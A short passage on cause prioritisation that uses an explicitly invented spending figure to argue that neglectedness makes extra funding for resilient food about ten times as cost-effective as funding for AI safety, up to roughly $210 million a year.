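Accounting for neglectedness raises the priority of resilient food. Suppose the world spends $20 million a year on it (an invented figure), and that doubling this would remove a tenth of the 0.21% risk, while doubling $1 billion of spending on AI safety would remove a hundredth of Ord's 10%. An extra dollar would then do about ten times as much good for resilient food as for AI safety. This advantage would last until yearly spending on resilient food reached roughly $210 million, after which an extra dollar would do more good for AI safety.
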